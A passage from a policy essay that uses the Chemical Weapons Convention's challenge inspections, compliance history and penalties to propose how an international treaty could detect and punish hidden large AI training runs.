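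A chip could also report its own location. A server at a known place would send it a message, and the chip would sign the reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within four milliseconds, the message and reply together travelled at most 1,200 kilometres, so the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. Several servers in different places could narrow down the location.

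Owners may prefer this method to a visit because it would reveal only a chip's rough location. But most of its security depends on the key, since anyone who extracted it could put another device in the declared place to respond in place of the missing chip. Scher and Thiergart think chips would probably need better protection against tampering before states could rely on the method's location reports.

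A treaty might exempt data centres with few chips to save inspectors' time, but Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites of about 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together. Six of them would hold enough H200s for the run in the example. Inspectors might have to register even fairly small sites, or restrict the links between them. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting chips in groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and slow ones to everything outside. The groups could still answer users' questions but could not exchange data fast enough to train a large model together efficiently.

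### Electricity and satellite images

A gap in the chip accounts does not show where the missing chips are. Electricity use can help locate them, because 29,000 H200s draw about 20 megawatts and 250,000 draw about 175, not counting cooling. A site that uses 175 megawatts needs a large grid connection or its own power station. Satellites may also detect its construction or, with infrared sensors, its waste heat.

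Twenty megawatts is much harder to notice, since many ordinary factories use that much. Suppose that a country has 2,000 industrial buildings of about this size, and that one more is a hidden data centre. Analysts have a method that flags a hidden centre 90% of the time and wrongly flags 2% of the other buildings. They should expect about 40 false alarms, so the chance that any one flagged building is the hidden centre is:

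0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 40) ≈ 2%

A second, independent clue would help a great deal. Suppose that records of equipment deliveries would point to a hidden centre 80% of the time and to an innocent building 5% of the time. If both methods flag the same building, the chance rises to:

(0.9 × 0.8) ÷ (0.9 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.05) ≈ 26%

That is a good reason to visit the building but a poor basis for accusing a government. The same was true of the OPCW's list of more than 100 Syrian locations, which became useful once inspectors could visit them. By late May 2026 inspectors had visited more than 20 locations, a few of which Assad had declared, and thought that Syria might have to declare at least four of them.

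Governments can also make a site harder to recognise, for example by placing it inside an existing industrial complex or dividing the work among several buildings. Each precaution costs money and usually means more people must keep the secret.

### People who know

Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, partly because they can help check many different claims. An engineer who has worked at a hidden data centre can identify the building, its purpose and the people in charge, which inspectors cannot do from satellite images.

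The chance that someone talks depends on how many people know and how willing they are. If 200 people know about a secret run and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance of at least one report is:

1 − (1 − 0.01)^200 ≈ 87%

If fear reduces each person's chance to 0.1%, the result falls to 18%. A government would choose loyal staff, tell most of them as little as possible and threaten their families if necessary. It might also need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering.

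Many people must have known parts of Syria's secret, but the OPCW could not locate the bombs while Assad was in power. Even after he lost power, it had trouble reaching witnesses. In October 2025 it gave the new authorities a list of people it wanted to interview, and a month later the authorities had not made any of them available. It later held several rounds of interviews with former weapons experts.

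Prosecutions may make such witnesses more cautious. Syrian authorities have arrested 18 people suspected of involvement in the programme, including senior officers and technical officials. Victims have a strong claim to see the perpetrators tried, but a technician who once filled bombs may hesitate to show inspectors where they are. An AI treaty could avoid part of this conflict by promising immunity and a safe country to move to for junior staff who report a hidden training run early, and by giving them a direct way to contact the inspectorate.

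A tip would be most useful when combined with the other evidence. If an engineer named a building, inspectors could check whether it used enough electricity and whether enough chips were unaccounted for to fill it. They would then have to get there quickly, before anyone removed the evidence. Someone removed 75 heavy cylinders near Aleppo after Syria had reported them to the OPCW, and data centre staff could erase logs in minutes.

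## Inspecting a suspected site on demand, and why no state has asked

A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention sends inspectors to a suspected site at short notice, whether or not the host has declared it. Trapp recalls that negotiators spent a large part of their time on such inspections. The OPCW's Technical Secretariat confirmed in July 2025 that no state had ever requested one (*Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection*, 2025), and no request had become public by early December 2026.

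### From request to report

The accusing state sends its request to the Director-General and the Executive Council at the same time. It must name the country, the point of entry and the treaty rule it believes the host has broken, and give the reasons for its suspicion. It can keep the exact location to itself until shortly before the inspectors travel. The deadlines that follow are in the Verification Annex, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*:

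| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Within 12 hours of the request | The Council may vote to stop the inspection |
| At least 12 hours before the inspectors land | The Director-General tells the host which site they will inspect |
| Up to 12 hours after they land | The host starts recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| Up to 24 hours after they land | The host accepts the boundary that the accuser drew around the site, or proposes another |
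| Up to 36 hours after they land | The host brings the inspectors to the boundary, where they begin watching the exits |
| Up to 108 hours after they land | The host lets them inside |
| Up to 84 hours | The inspectors work on site, and stay longer only if the host agrees |
| Within 72 hours of their return | They submit a preliminary report, which goes to both states and the Council |
| Within 30 days of the inspection's end | They submit the final report |

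The Council can stop an inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope, according to *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. Stopping one takes the votes of three quarters of the Council's full membership, or 31 of 41, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. Tucker, who edited the proceedings of a 2002 workshop on these inspections, points out that every missing vote therefore helps the accuser. If the Council fails to meet within 12 hours, the inspection goes ahead.

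Most of the delay comes from arguing about the boundary. A host that dislikes the accuser's boundary may propose a wider one, and if the two sides still disagree after 72 hours at the site, the host's boundary stands. The host may want a wider boundary to keep inspectors away from a secret building or to have more places to hide things. In the meantime, the inspectors may take air, soil and waste samples in a 50-metre-wide strip outside the boundary.

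Inspectors may also search lorries leaving the site, within the limits of managed access, but not people or private cars. In one trial at a chemical plant, dozens of vehicles left together when the shift changed, so the inspectors concentrated on tankers and lorries carrying drums. Until the inspectors reach the site, the host may watch its own gates. According to Tucker, the OPCW considered this procedure "utterly lacking in credibility".

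The host can take up to 120 hours before letting inspectors into a building, counting 12 hours of notice and 108 hours of waiting. A pesticide plant gets the same warning before a routine visit. Apart from reaching undeclared sites, the main advantage of a challenge inspection is that inspectors can be at the gate within 48 hours of the notice.

### Rehearsals

In June 1992, Spain sent a report on a trial challenge inspection to the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that was still negotiating the Convention. By 2002 at least eight countries, including Brazil, India and Pakistan, had run trials, some with OPCW staff. In Brazil, some inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood only about 75% of what they heard.

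The Secretariat also estimated that a team could collect and analyse at most five to seven samples on site during an inspection. Tucker's workshop used an imaginary case in which the OPCW had to fly 30 inspectors to a country served by two airlines, each with ten free seats a day. The participants recommended sending a small advance team to start watching the site while the other inspectors and the equipment followed.

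The OPCW still trains for these inspections. In May 2025, 13 inspectors practised complex scenarios in Slovakia with real chemical agents. Its member states are less prepared. At the end of that month, 51 of the 193 had not designated a point of entry for inspectors, and 20 had given no usable answer about visas.

### Iran and Syria

For more than two decades, the United States has accused Iran of keeping a chemical weapons programme but has not asked for an inspection. In January 2002 John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, told diplomats in Geneva that challenge inspections might sometimes be "the most appropriate mechanism" for settling such concerns. Iran denied the charge.

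The accusations have continued. *Countering Iran's Covert Chemical Weapons Program* (Stricker, 2026) reports that the United States, Israel and several Western allies assess that Iran has long had an illicit programme. It also cites allegations that the government may have used poisonous chemicals against protesters in January 2026. The memo comes from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran.

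On 7 April 2018, a chlorine attack killed about 43 people in Douma, near Damascus. A week later, the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three sites they linked to Syria's chemical weapons. Paul Walker of Green Cross International, an environmental group, asked why governments with such specific intelligence had not requested a challenge inspection. Greengarden argues in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that they should have.

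One of the three targets was the Barzah research centre near Damascus. The OPCW was already inspecting it under a special Council decision, and on the last two visits before the strikes its inspectors had found no scheduled chemicals and no activity that broke the treaty. Greengarden gives reasons to doubt these results. Syria had more than five weeks' warning before the first visit, in February 2017, because it postponed the inspectors' arrival on security grounds, and the inspectors did not see every area. A challenge inspection would have given Syria less time to prepare, but it could easily have produced another clean result.

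The Council's special terms for Syria had also given members a stronger right than a challenge inspection. From 2013 the Secretariat had to inspect any site that a member named as part of the Syrian programme, unless the Director-General thought the visit unwarranted or consultations settled the matter. Trapp notes that the Council could not stop such a visit, yet no member used this right either. The OPCW instead sent its fact-finding and declaration teams with the Syrian government's consent.

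### Salisbury and Ukraine

After the 2018 Salisbury poisoning, Britain opened a criminal investigation and invited the OPCW to confirm what the poison was. Under Article IX, a state that receives a formal request for clarification must answer within ten days. According to Trapp, Britain demanded an explanation from Russia without following this procedure. It could also have requested an inspection of the Russian research centre at Shikhany, but inspectors would have been looking for signs of work that might have involved only small quantities of agent.

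Other governments did use the clarification procedure after the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned in 2020. Four years later they were still waiting for a credible answer, according to *Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine Tests Global Norms to Breaking Point*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI.

Ukraine and its allies have tried nearly every option except a challenge inspection. In October 2023, the United States and six other countries sent Russia a formal request for clarification about alleged chemical attacks by its forces, and five more countries joined later. Russia denied the allegations, according to FDD (2024). Ukraine then invited the OPCW to make a technical assistance visit, which took place in July 2024 (Rozei, 2024, *OPCW Visits Ukraine on Chemical Weapons Allegations*). At Ukraine's request, the OPCW also examined three incidents from October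 2024 and found more evidence of chemical weapons use (Rozei, 2025, *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*).

These missions could identify a chemical but not the person who used it. In 2025 Ukraine therefore asked the Director-General to take steps towards an independent investigation, according to Hit 96.7's *Ukraine urges investigation into alleged Russian chemical weapons use*. The Secretariat has since agreed to lend experts to Ukraine's own effort to identify the perpetrators, which the UK government welcomed in its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*. By November 2026 Ukraine had counted more than 14,000 cases since 2022. Officials from 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop its alleged use of chemical weapons and asked the OPCW to help identify those responsible, according to Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on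 Russia to halt alleged use* (2026).

A challenge inspection would not have helped Ukraine much. RUSI explains that Ukraine could not request one on its own territory, but another member could. Inspectors would need a ceasefire to work at the front, and the attackers would probably destroy evidence before the inspectors arrived. Inspecting a depot in Russia would be safer, but finding the tear gas CS there would prove little, because police can lawfully use it.

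Russia has not requested a challenge inspection either, although one could test its accusation that Ukraine is making chemical weapons. In October 2025 it showed the OPCW what it called evidence of a Ukrainian cache, though FDD's *To Distract From Its Own Violations, Russia Accuses Ukraine Anew* (2025) dismisses all of Russia's earlier claims as groundless. Russia has sent the OPCW about 40 notes in three years and hopes that experts will visit in 2027, according to Sputnik's *俄常驻禁化武组织代表：禁化武组织专家或于2027年访问俄罗斯* (2026). But Sputnik's *莫斯科正在與禁化武組織積極開展合作以調查烏方使用有毒物質的情況* (2026) reports that Russia has asked for technical assistance on its own territory, where the experts would not see any of the alleged Ukrainian production sites.

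### Testing the explanations

Governments rarely say why they did not request an inspection. The table gives a rough judgement of how well the usual explanations fit the four cases.

| Explanation | Iran | Syria, 2018 | Salisbury | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A request would expose intelligence | Good fit | Poor | Good | Fair |
| A clean result would clear a cheat | Good | Good | Good | Fair |
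| The accused would retaliate | Fair | Poor | Fair | Fair |
| The accuser might pay for an abusive request | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| The host would have time to remove evidence | Fair | Fair | Good | Good |
| The accused was powerful or had a powerful friend | Poor | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| A gentler route was available | Poor | Good | Good | Good |

A request must include "all appropriate information" behind the suspicion. The accuser can read that phrase narrowly, and its observer can tell the inspectors more in confidence. But naming one building may still reveal a source, such as an engineer who works there. That risk could explain American caution over Iran, but not the choice in Syria, where the missile strikes revealed which buildings the three governments suspected.

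The fear of a clean result is easier to understand with numbers. Suppose that a government is 80% sure that a site makes nerve agent, and that inspectors would find proof half the time if it did. If they find nothing, the probability that the site is guilty becomes:

(0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2) ≈ 67%

If international inspectors find nothing, the accuser should still think the site is probably in violation, but the accused can publicize the result. Laura Holgate, a former Obama administration official, warned that if the OPCW inspected in Syria and found nothing, Russia would gain "ammunition to discredit the organization's efforts". Greengarden doesn't consider this a good enough reason not to request an inspection.

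An inspection in Iran might have prompted a retaliatory request to inspect an American site, and Cuba had accused the United States of breaking the treaty at its Guantanamo Bay base. Britain had less to fear because its officials had rehearsed such inspections at their own sensitive sites.

The penalty for abuse explains almost nothing about why no state has asked for an inspection. None of the four cases was frivolous. Even if one had been, the Council may consider charging a state that makes an abusive request for part of the inspection's cost, which would have been trivial compared with the price of 100 missiles.

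Powerful allies protect a suspected state from inspection less than critics of the treaty often assume. Russia would have needed 31 Council votes to stop an inspection in Syria, and in July 2020, 29 members voted for the Council's demands on Syria. Russia could still dispute the findings and veto any action at the UN Security Council, so an accuser had less to gain from an inspection. In the Salisbury and Ukraine cases, Russia was the suspect. This explanation does not fit Iran in 2002, which had no ally able to protect it in the same way.

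The availability of gentler routes fits three of the four cases and is probably the main reason no state has asked for an on-demand inspection. These routes need no public accusation, and the host's consent makes them safer for inspectors. But the host can also influence the rules. Trapp notes that the Syrian teams depended on what Syria, and later Russia, would support, and that nobody had agreed on standards of proof in advance, which left the teams' conclusions open to challenge.

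The lack of past requests also discourages new ones. Trapp thinks governments feared that a failed first inspection would damage the procedure. Each year without a request makes the first one more dramatic and gives governments another reason to choose a different option.

### Whether an unused right deters

Supporters reply that the right to request an inspection can discourage violations even if no state uses it. Bolton called challenge inspections "a deterrent to would-be violators", and a planner choosing a site for a secret plant has to consider that inspectors might come.

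Four cases without a request are too few to show that governments would never make one. If governments requested an inspection in one serious case out of five, the chance of no request in four cases would be about 41% (0.8^4). If they requested one in half of such cases, the chance would be about 6%. The record therefore suggests that requests are unlikely, but a cheat cannot be sure that none will come. With a one-in-five chance of a request and an even chance that inspectors find proof, the risk of exposure would be 10%. That might deter a government that values its reputation, but it would hardly have deterred Assad, who used sarin while inspectors were already questioning his officials.

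Better evidence would have to come from the people who made such decisions. A defector might describe a project that a government cancelled or moved for fear of a challenge inspection. The documents that Syria's new government has given the OPCW might show whether Assad's officials worried about challenge inspections when choosing where to hide their weapons. If those officials wrote at length about routine visits and satellites but never about challenge inspections, the case for deterrence would be weaker.

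### Short-notice inspections that states did use

The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other regularly. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five, or 185 in all. The inspectors named the site after landing, and the host had nine hours to get them there.

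The START treaty of 1991 used similar inspections for long-range nuclear weapons. Under its successor, New START, each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year, and together they carried out 328 before the pandemic halted inspections in 2020.

Both sides had the same quota and expected each other to use it, so either could use these rights without accusing or insulting the other. Neither had to worry about retaliation, because the other side's inspectors were coming anyway.

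These inspectors could visit only the kinds of sites the treaties specified, mostly declared bases and factories. In 1987 the United States had proposed inspections almost anywhere, but it backed away when the Soviet Union seemed ready to accept, partly because American agencies did not want Soviet inspectors at their own secret sites.

A 1986 European agreement, signed in Stockholm, is closer to the chemical procedure. It required states to announce large military exercises, and a state that doubted another's compliance could demand an inspection. The host had to let inspectors in within 36 hours, but no state had to accept more than three inspections a year. American officers made the first one in the Soviet Union in August 1987, and such visits soon became normal. Inspections demanded on suspicion can therefore become routine, at least when the stakes are low and governments start using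 their right to demand them early.

The INF Treaty also provided for permanent inspectors. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) describes how 30 Americans lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left the gate. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

### Securing evidence before giving notice

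The Convention's deadlines suit evidence that is hard to move. A site can send a two-terabyte model over a ten-gigabit-per-second line in under half an hour, so during 12 hours of notice it could send out 27 such models and delete its logs. The chemical rules also exempt people from searches at the exit, so an engineer could walk out with the weights on a drive in a pocket.

Computing hardware is much harder to remove. A training run of 10^26 operations in 100 days takes about 29,000 Nvidia H200 chips, usually eight to a server. The roughly 3,600 servers weigh about 130 kilograms each, or some 470 tonnes in total, and inspectors watching the gate would notice the lorries needed to move them.

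An AI treaty should therefore make it a breach to run a large data centre without declaring it. Inspectors at a suspected secret site would then only have to find and count the chips. They would not have to prove what the chips had computed, which might be impossible if the staff had erased everything.

At a declared data centre, the suspicion would usually concern an undeclared training run, so the logs would matter more. The inspectorate would have to secure them before telling anyone it was coming. Daily hashes would reveal later changes to a log but could not restore a deleted one, so the site would also need to write an encrypted copy of its logs to a sealed recorder that its staff could not erase. Inspectors would open the recorder only during an inspection, under agreed limits on what they could read.

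Records held by outsiders would also help, but asking an electricity company about one building could warn its owner. Utilities and network operators could instead report on all large users every month, so that no request singled out a suspect. If the government itself were cheating, it could falsify these reports too, so inspectors would have to compare them with satellite images and chip deliveries.

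Inspectors would also need to arrive sooner. An inspectorate could keep small teams in the countries with the most computing, as at Votkinsk, and send them to any site within a few hours' travel. The deadlines might then look like this:

| Step | Chemical inspection | Possible AI inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Securing records | The host starts logging vehicles up to 12 hours after the inspectors land | Sealed recorders and monthly reports collect records before any notice |
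| Notice of the site | At least 12 hours before they land | On arrival at the gate |
| Access to the buildings | Up to 108 hours after they land | Two hours, to count chips and trace cables |
| Access to protected information | By negotiation, within the same limit | 24 hours, with the computers' records frozen meanwhile |
| Time on site | 84 hours | Two weeks |

Two hours would be enough for safety instructions and a call to the capital. The extra day would give the company time to protect its secrets while inspectors watched the network connections. Deleting a required record after notice was given would itself be a breach, because otherwise a developer that destroyed the evidence would receive the same clean report as an honest one.

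The inspectors would need different skills too. According to Tucker, the OPCW did not recruit forensic computing experts in 2002, so its teams could examine a hard disk only as far as their own knowledge allowed.

### Letting an anomaly start the inspection

Faster inspections don't help if governments are afraid to request them. The OPCW's staff cannot act on their own suspicions either, because the Secretariat "cannot initiate any investigation", as the Director-General reminded members in October 2025 (OPCW, 2025).

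Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a way around this. Their article, which Uppsala University published in June 2026, grew out of a two-day research event in April. It draws on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. Treaties between two states relied on the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time, while treaties among many states used inspectors from an institution 47.4% of the time. Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as the parties' own inspectors did.

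The paper therefore proposes a design in which continuous monitoring comes first. A global network would collect data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing use, along with measurements that companies volunteered. Inspectors would visit sites when the data looked wrong, when a state asked, or as part of routine checks on the most important sites. Certain computing anomalies would automatically start a challenge inspection, so no government would have to make an accusation.

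The figures support a permanent inspectorate with good instruments for a treaty among many states, but they show only what treaties contained, not how well the inspections worked. The proposal for automatic triggers rests on a separate historical claim, that states don't use challenge inspections when the violator has a great-power patron. The article gives no figures for this claim, and the four chemical cases support it only in part. But automatic triggers would also help prevent retaliation, and sometimes the exposure of intelligence, because no state would have to make an accusation when an instrument raised the alarm.

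### How many alarms an inspectorate could handle

An anomaly might be a site drawing full power for three weeks while its operator reports light use. The explanation could be innocent, such as a faulty meter or a new customer whose work was left out of the reports.

Suppose that instruments check 2,000 data centres every month and wrongly raise an alarm 1% of the time. That gives 240 false alarms a year, more than the 200 industry inspections the OPCW made in 2025. If there is one real violation a year and the instruments catch it 90% of the time, the chance that any given alarm is real is:

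0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 240) ≈ 0.4%

Restricting the triggers to the 200 largest sites reduces false alarms to 24 a year and raises the chance that an alarm is real to about 3.6%. An inspectorate could make that many visits, though about 27 out of 28 would find nothing. It could screen the alarms by asking operators to explain them, as Article IX lets states do. Asking would also warn an operator who was cheating, so the inspectorate could ask only where a sealed recorder had already secured the logs.

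A high rate of innocent results has the advantage that an inspection is no disgrace. The inspectorate could also mix triggered visits with an equal number of random ones, without telling the host which kind it was receiving. A government with secret intelligence could then suggest a site in confidence, and the host would not learn that anyone had named it. The Convention's rules for choosing catch-all plants contain the beginnings of this idea. They mention proposals from member states, on a basis for the members to agree.

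### Who sets the trigger

Whoever chooses the alarm level largely decides who gets inspected. If governments had to approve every change by consensus, each could block a level that might trigger inspections of its own companies. If the inspectorate chose alone, governments would suspect it of targeting particular countries.

The treaty's council could instead decide how many triggered inspections to allow each year, say 24, and let the technical staff adjust the instruments to produce about that number. Members could audit the settings afterwards for bias. The staff would have to keep the exact alarm levels secret in the meantime, since a developer that knew them could stay just below them. The council could also keep the chemical treaty's power to stop an inspection by a three-quarters vote. An operator might try to exhaust the quota by causing false alarms, so the council should be able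 to raise the quota during the year.

Governments have been reluctant to give up this much control. Andersson Sundén and colleagues take much of their design from the organisation set up to monitor the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty with sensors around the world. Even under that treaty, a suspicious signal leads to an inspection only if a member requests one and at least 30 of the 51 members of the executive council approve it. The treaty has also never entered into force.

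In 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors civilian nuclear programmes, used its own authority to request a special inspection of two sites in North Korea. North Korea refused, and within weeks announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Even an inspectorate that can act without an accusation from another state needs governments to support it when the host refuses access.

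The United States and China would probably resist automatic inspections of military or intelligence data centres. American law already allows the president to refuse a chemical inspection that may threaten national security. Inspections could more realistically start at commercial sites, with each side allowed the same number of short-notice visits, as under the INF Treaty. In the first year, inspectors could visit sites chosen at random while the instruments ran without triggering inspections. Before agreeing to let alarms trigger inspections, both governments could then see how many alarms their own companies would have set off.

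## Acting on a violation and keeping an inspectorate running

Inspectors can report that a state has broken the Convention, but only governments can penalise it. Governments also pay the inspectors, and in November 2026 the largest contributor was behind on its dues.

### From a finding to a penalty

The Executive Council acts first. It consults the state concerned and asks it to put matters right within a set time. If the state doesn't, the Council can recommend that the Conference of all members act under Article XII. Trapp lists the Conference's options:

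- It can suspend some of the state's rights until the state complies.
- If the breach could seriously damage the treaty's aims, it can recommend collective measures to members. Each government then decides whether to follow the recommendation, and the measures cannot include force.
- It can take especially grave cases to the UN General Assembly or Security Council. The Executive Council can also do this directly.

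The Security Council can order the strongest penalty, sanctions that bind every country, but these are also the easiest to block because any of its five permanent members can veto them.

In 2021, Syria became the first member to lose rights. Stricker (2025) urged Washington to give Russia a 90-day ultimatum and then seek the same penalty. Russia was still free to stand for election to the Executive Council in November 2026, so members had not taken up the idea.

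### Lapses and violations

The OPCW has been patient with members that are late with declarations or national laws. At the end of 1999, almost a third of initial declarations were missing. The Secretariat called such failures "implementation deficiencies" rather than non-compliance. Its staff visited capitals, sometimes collected declarations on the spot, and helped governments draft laws. In 2003 members gave themselves two years to catch up, but ten years later 97 of them still lacked some of the necessary measures. In November 2025, 62 members had no law or only a partial one, which suggests slow progress.

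A more serious test came when the United States, Russia and Libya were about to miss the final deadline of April 2012 for destroying their chemical weapons. After more than a year of negotiation, members let them continue on condition that each set a completion date, report regularly and accept visits from the Council. Members briefly considered penalties under Article XII but decided that these would endanger cooperation. They did not amend the deadline either, because that would have made the delay look normal. Trapp considers the outcome a success. It helped that all three governments were willing to finish destroying their weapons.

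Patience worked badly with Syria, which was hiding weapons rather than running late. Caves and Carus (2022) write in *Controlling Chemical Weapons in the New International Order* that members rarely made important decisions without consensus during the Convention's first 15 years. In November 2017 the Council considered two opposing drafts and agreed on neither. In one, Iran and Russia questioned the investigators' findings on the Khan Shaykhun sarin attack. In the other, Colombia, Estonia, Saudi Arabia and the United States blamed Syria and listed what it had to do. The Salisbury poisoning deepened the split, and the 2018 review conference ended without an agreed final document.

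Under a strict consensus rule, Syria's allies could have blocked every decision against Syria. FDD (2024) points out that the two-thirds rule let Russia's group delay major decisions but not stop them. A Chinese diplomat complained in China Daily (2025), however, that members now call for votes by default instead of talking.

The Convention does not rank breaches by severity, so governments must decide each time whether a breach is a lapse or a violation. An AI treaty could settle much of this in advance. It could class a late chip register as a lapse, which would bring an offer of help, and an undeclared training run above the threshold as a violation, which would bring penalties.

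### Who may name the culprit

The Syrian government asked that the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission not identify culprits, according to the Arms Control Association's *The OPCW Is More Necessary Than Ever* (2025). After Russia's veto closed the joint UN-OPCW body that did name culprits, Britain called for a replacement inside the OPCW. Members approved the replacement by 82 votes to 24 at a special session in June 2018.

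Opponents argued that members had in effect amended the Convention, and that a single vote against should have blocked the amendment. They also argued that the new power encroached on the Security Council's authority.

Supporters can point to the Conference's existing duty to review compliance and promote the treaty's purpose. The rules for investigating alleged use already let inspectors collect information about where a weapon came from. The new team only gathers evidence, while the Council and the Conference decide who was responsible and what to do. Trapp treats the 2018 decision as legally binding.

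The supporters have the better case, because the Council cannot ask a state to correct a breach until someone has established which state committed it. But the Convention sets no standard of proof for such findings, which makes them easier to dispute. Trapp warns against confusing a state's breach of a treaty with the criminal guilt of individuals. The OPCW is not a court, but it can pass evidence to a UN body that assists national prosecutors.

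The dispute soon spread to the 2019 budget, which included money for the new team. In late 2018 Iran proposed a series of changes, but members rejected them all and passed the budget by 99 votes to 27.

In AI, identifying the responsible state would often be easier, because a hidden data centre stands on some government's territory. It would be harder if a front company had rented chips in several countries or someone had stolen a model's weights. An AI treaty should therefore give its inspectorate explicit power to name those responsible, and should specify how strong the evidence must be.

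### Russia loses its seat

Members can also penalise a state informally by not electing it to the Executive Council. In November 2023 Russia failed to win a seat for the first time in the OPCW's history, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Fails To Win Seat on Chemical Watchdog Board* (2023). It fell one vote short of the 66 it needed. Before the vote, a Russian deputy minister had accused the United States and its allies of trying to push Russia out, as TASS's *Russia voted off OPCW Executive Council* reported.

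Russia has failed every year since, and its support has shrunk:

| Election | Votes for Russia | Winners of the contested seats |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 65 | Lithuania, Poland, Ukraine |
| November 2025 | 51 | Slovenia (122 votes), Slovakia (107), Ukraine |
| November 2026 | 46 | Poland (117), Estonia (111) |

The 2025 totals come from TASS, and the 2026 totals come from the Ukrainian news agency UNN (*Россия в четвёртый раз подряд не вошла в Исполнительный совет ОЗХО*, 2026).

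After the latest vote, Russia's envoy, Vladimir Tarabrin, complained that one political and military bloc now held more than a third of the Council's seats, according to the Russian state broadcaster Vesti's *Более трети мест в совете ОЗХО заняли страны с единым политическим интересом* (2026). If he is right, the bloc can block any decision of substance, since that takes only 14 of the 41 members withholding their votes. It would still need other members' votes to pass anything.

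Losing the seat deprived Russia of a vote and some standing, but Ukraine has continued to report chemical attacks. The penalty also depends on regional politics. In 2025 the Eastern European group had five candidates for three seats, so members held a secret ballot. The OPCW's *Report of the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025) records that Iran won a seat by acclamation at the same session, although the United States dissociated itself from the decision. A working group on the election rules could not agree on any recommendation, and members gave it another year.

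### An "IAEA for AI"

Voting the United States or China off the council of an AI treaty would make little sense, because most of the work to be inspected takes place in those two countries. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) avoids this problem by reserving 13 of the 35 seats on its board for countries with advanced nuclear technology. Members elect countries to the other 22 seats for two years. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), who compare the IAEA with the OPCW and three other arms control arrangements in *Governing dual-use technologies*, suggest that an AI body would similarly have to recognise the leading AI powers while representing everyone else.

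Their other lessons also favour parts of the IAEA model. They consider strong inspection powers essential, and contrast the IAEA and OPCW with the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors and failed to detect a secret Soviet programme. They recommend in-house technical experts who can keep up with the field. They note that both agencies reward membership by helping countries use nuclear energy or chemistry peacefully, and suggest that an AI agreement could share safe applications.

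The IAEA is a weaker model for enforcement because it reports violations to the Security Council but cannot punish anyone. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed a secret nuclear programme, and IAEA inspectors then found Iran in breach of its obligations. The Security Council imposed sanctions, and in 2015 Iran accepted limits and close monitoring in return for relief. Accurate inspection could not save that deal after a major party, the United States, left in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. IAEA inspectors confirmed that Iran at first kept to the limits, but it later began to exceed them.

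Wasil and colleagues leave it to future research to determine how to respond to confirmed violations of an AI agreement. The nuclear and chemical cases suggest that slow responses will be a problem. The first UN sanctions on Iran came in December 2006, more than four years after its programme became public. Syria lost its vote four years after the Ltamenah attacks. In four years, a developer could complete 14 consecutive 100-day training runs.

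Reserved seats would also give the most likely suspects a permanent vote. Under the chemical treaty, neither the accuser nor the accused may vote on stopping a challenge inspection. An AI treaty could partly fix the problem by applying the same rule to votes on penalties.

### Penalties for a hidden training run

An AI treaty could threaten a violator with several penalties. This table gives a rough judgement of how they compare:

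| Penalty | How soon it would hurt | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|
| More inspections and permanent monitors | Days | The host, by refusing entry |
| Loss of rented computing abroad | Days | Governments where the data centres stand |
| Exclusion from markets | Weeks to months | Governments of the largest markets |
| Loss of new chips | Months to years | The few countries that make the chips or the machines for making them |
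| Loss of voting rights | Nine months in Syria's case, after the Council's demands | Just over a third of the members voting |
| UN sanctions | Months to years | Any permanent member of the Security Council |

More inspections should come first because they are quick and produce evidence. But they would do little against a government that keeps its most important site secret.

Losing access to rented computing power hurts only developers that depend on it. Market exclusion, which the European Commission can already impose, hurts companies that sell their models. Neither penalty would affect a military project that runs on its own chips.

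A chip embargo sounds more powerful, but a country can keep using the chips it already has. Take the imaginary country from the chip accounts, which began the year with 3.6 million chips and would have ended it with five million. Without new deliveries it would still have:

3,600,000 − 200,000 exported − 300,000 scrapped = 3,100,000 chips

That is 38% fewer chips than planned, but enough for more than 100 simultaneous training runs at California's threshold, even if all the chips were H200s. An embargo would slow work on the country's next generation of models but would not stop the current generation.

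An embargo would also affect countries unevenly. Other countries would find it very hard to deprive the United States of chips that American companies design, while China has less to lose because it is already under export controls.

A veto is less likely to block a penalty that starts automatically unless members vote to stop it. Under the 2015 Iran deal, if a participant complained that Iran was in serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto could therefore only help restore the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the result. An AI treaty could similarly halt chip deliveries 14 days after inspectors confirmed a hidden training run, unless two thirds of its council voted to let them continue. Governments would still have to enforce the halt.

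### After the weights have been copied

Penalties can deter the next violation, reduce what the violator gains from the current one and limit how widely it can use the model, even though they cannot undo a training run or guarantee that every copy of the weights is gone.

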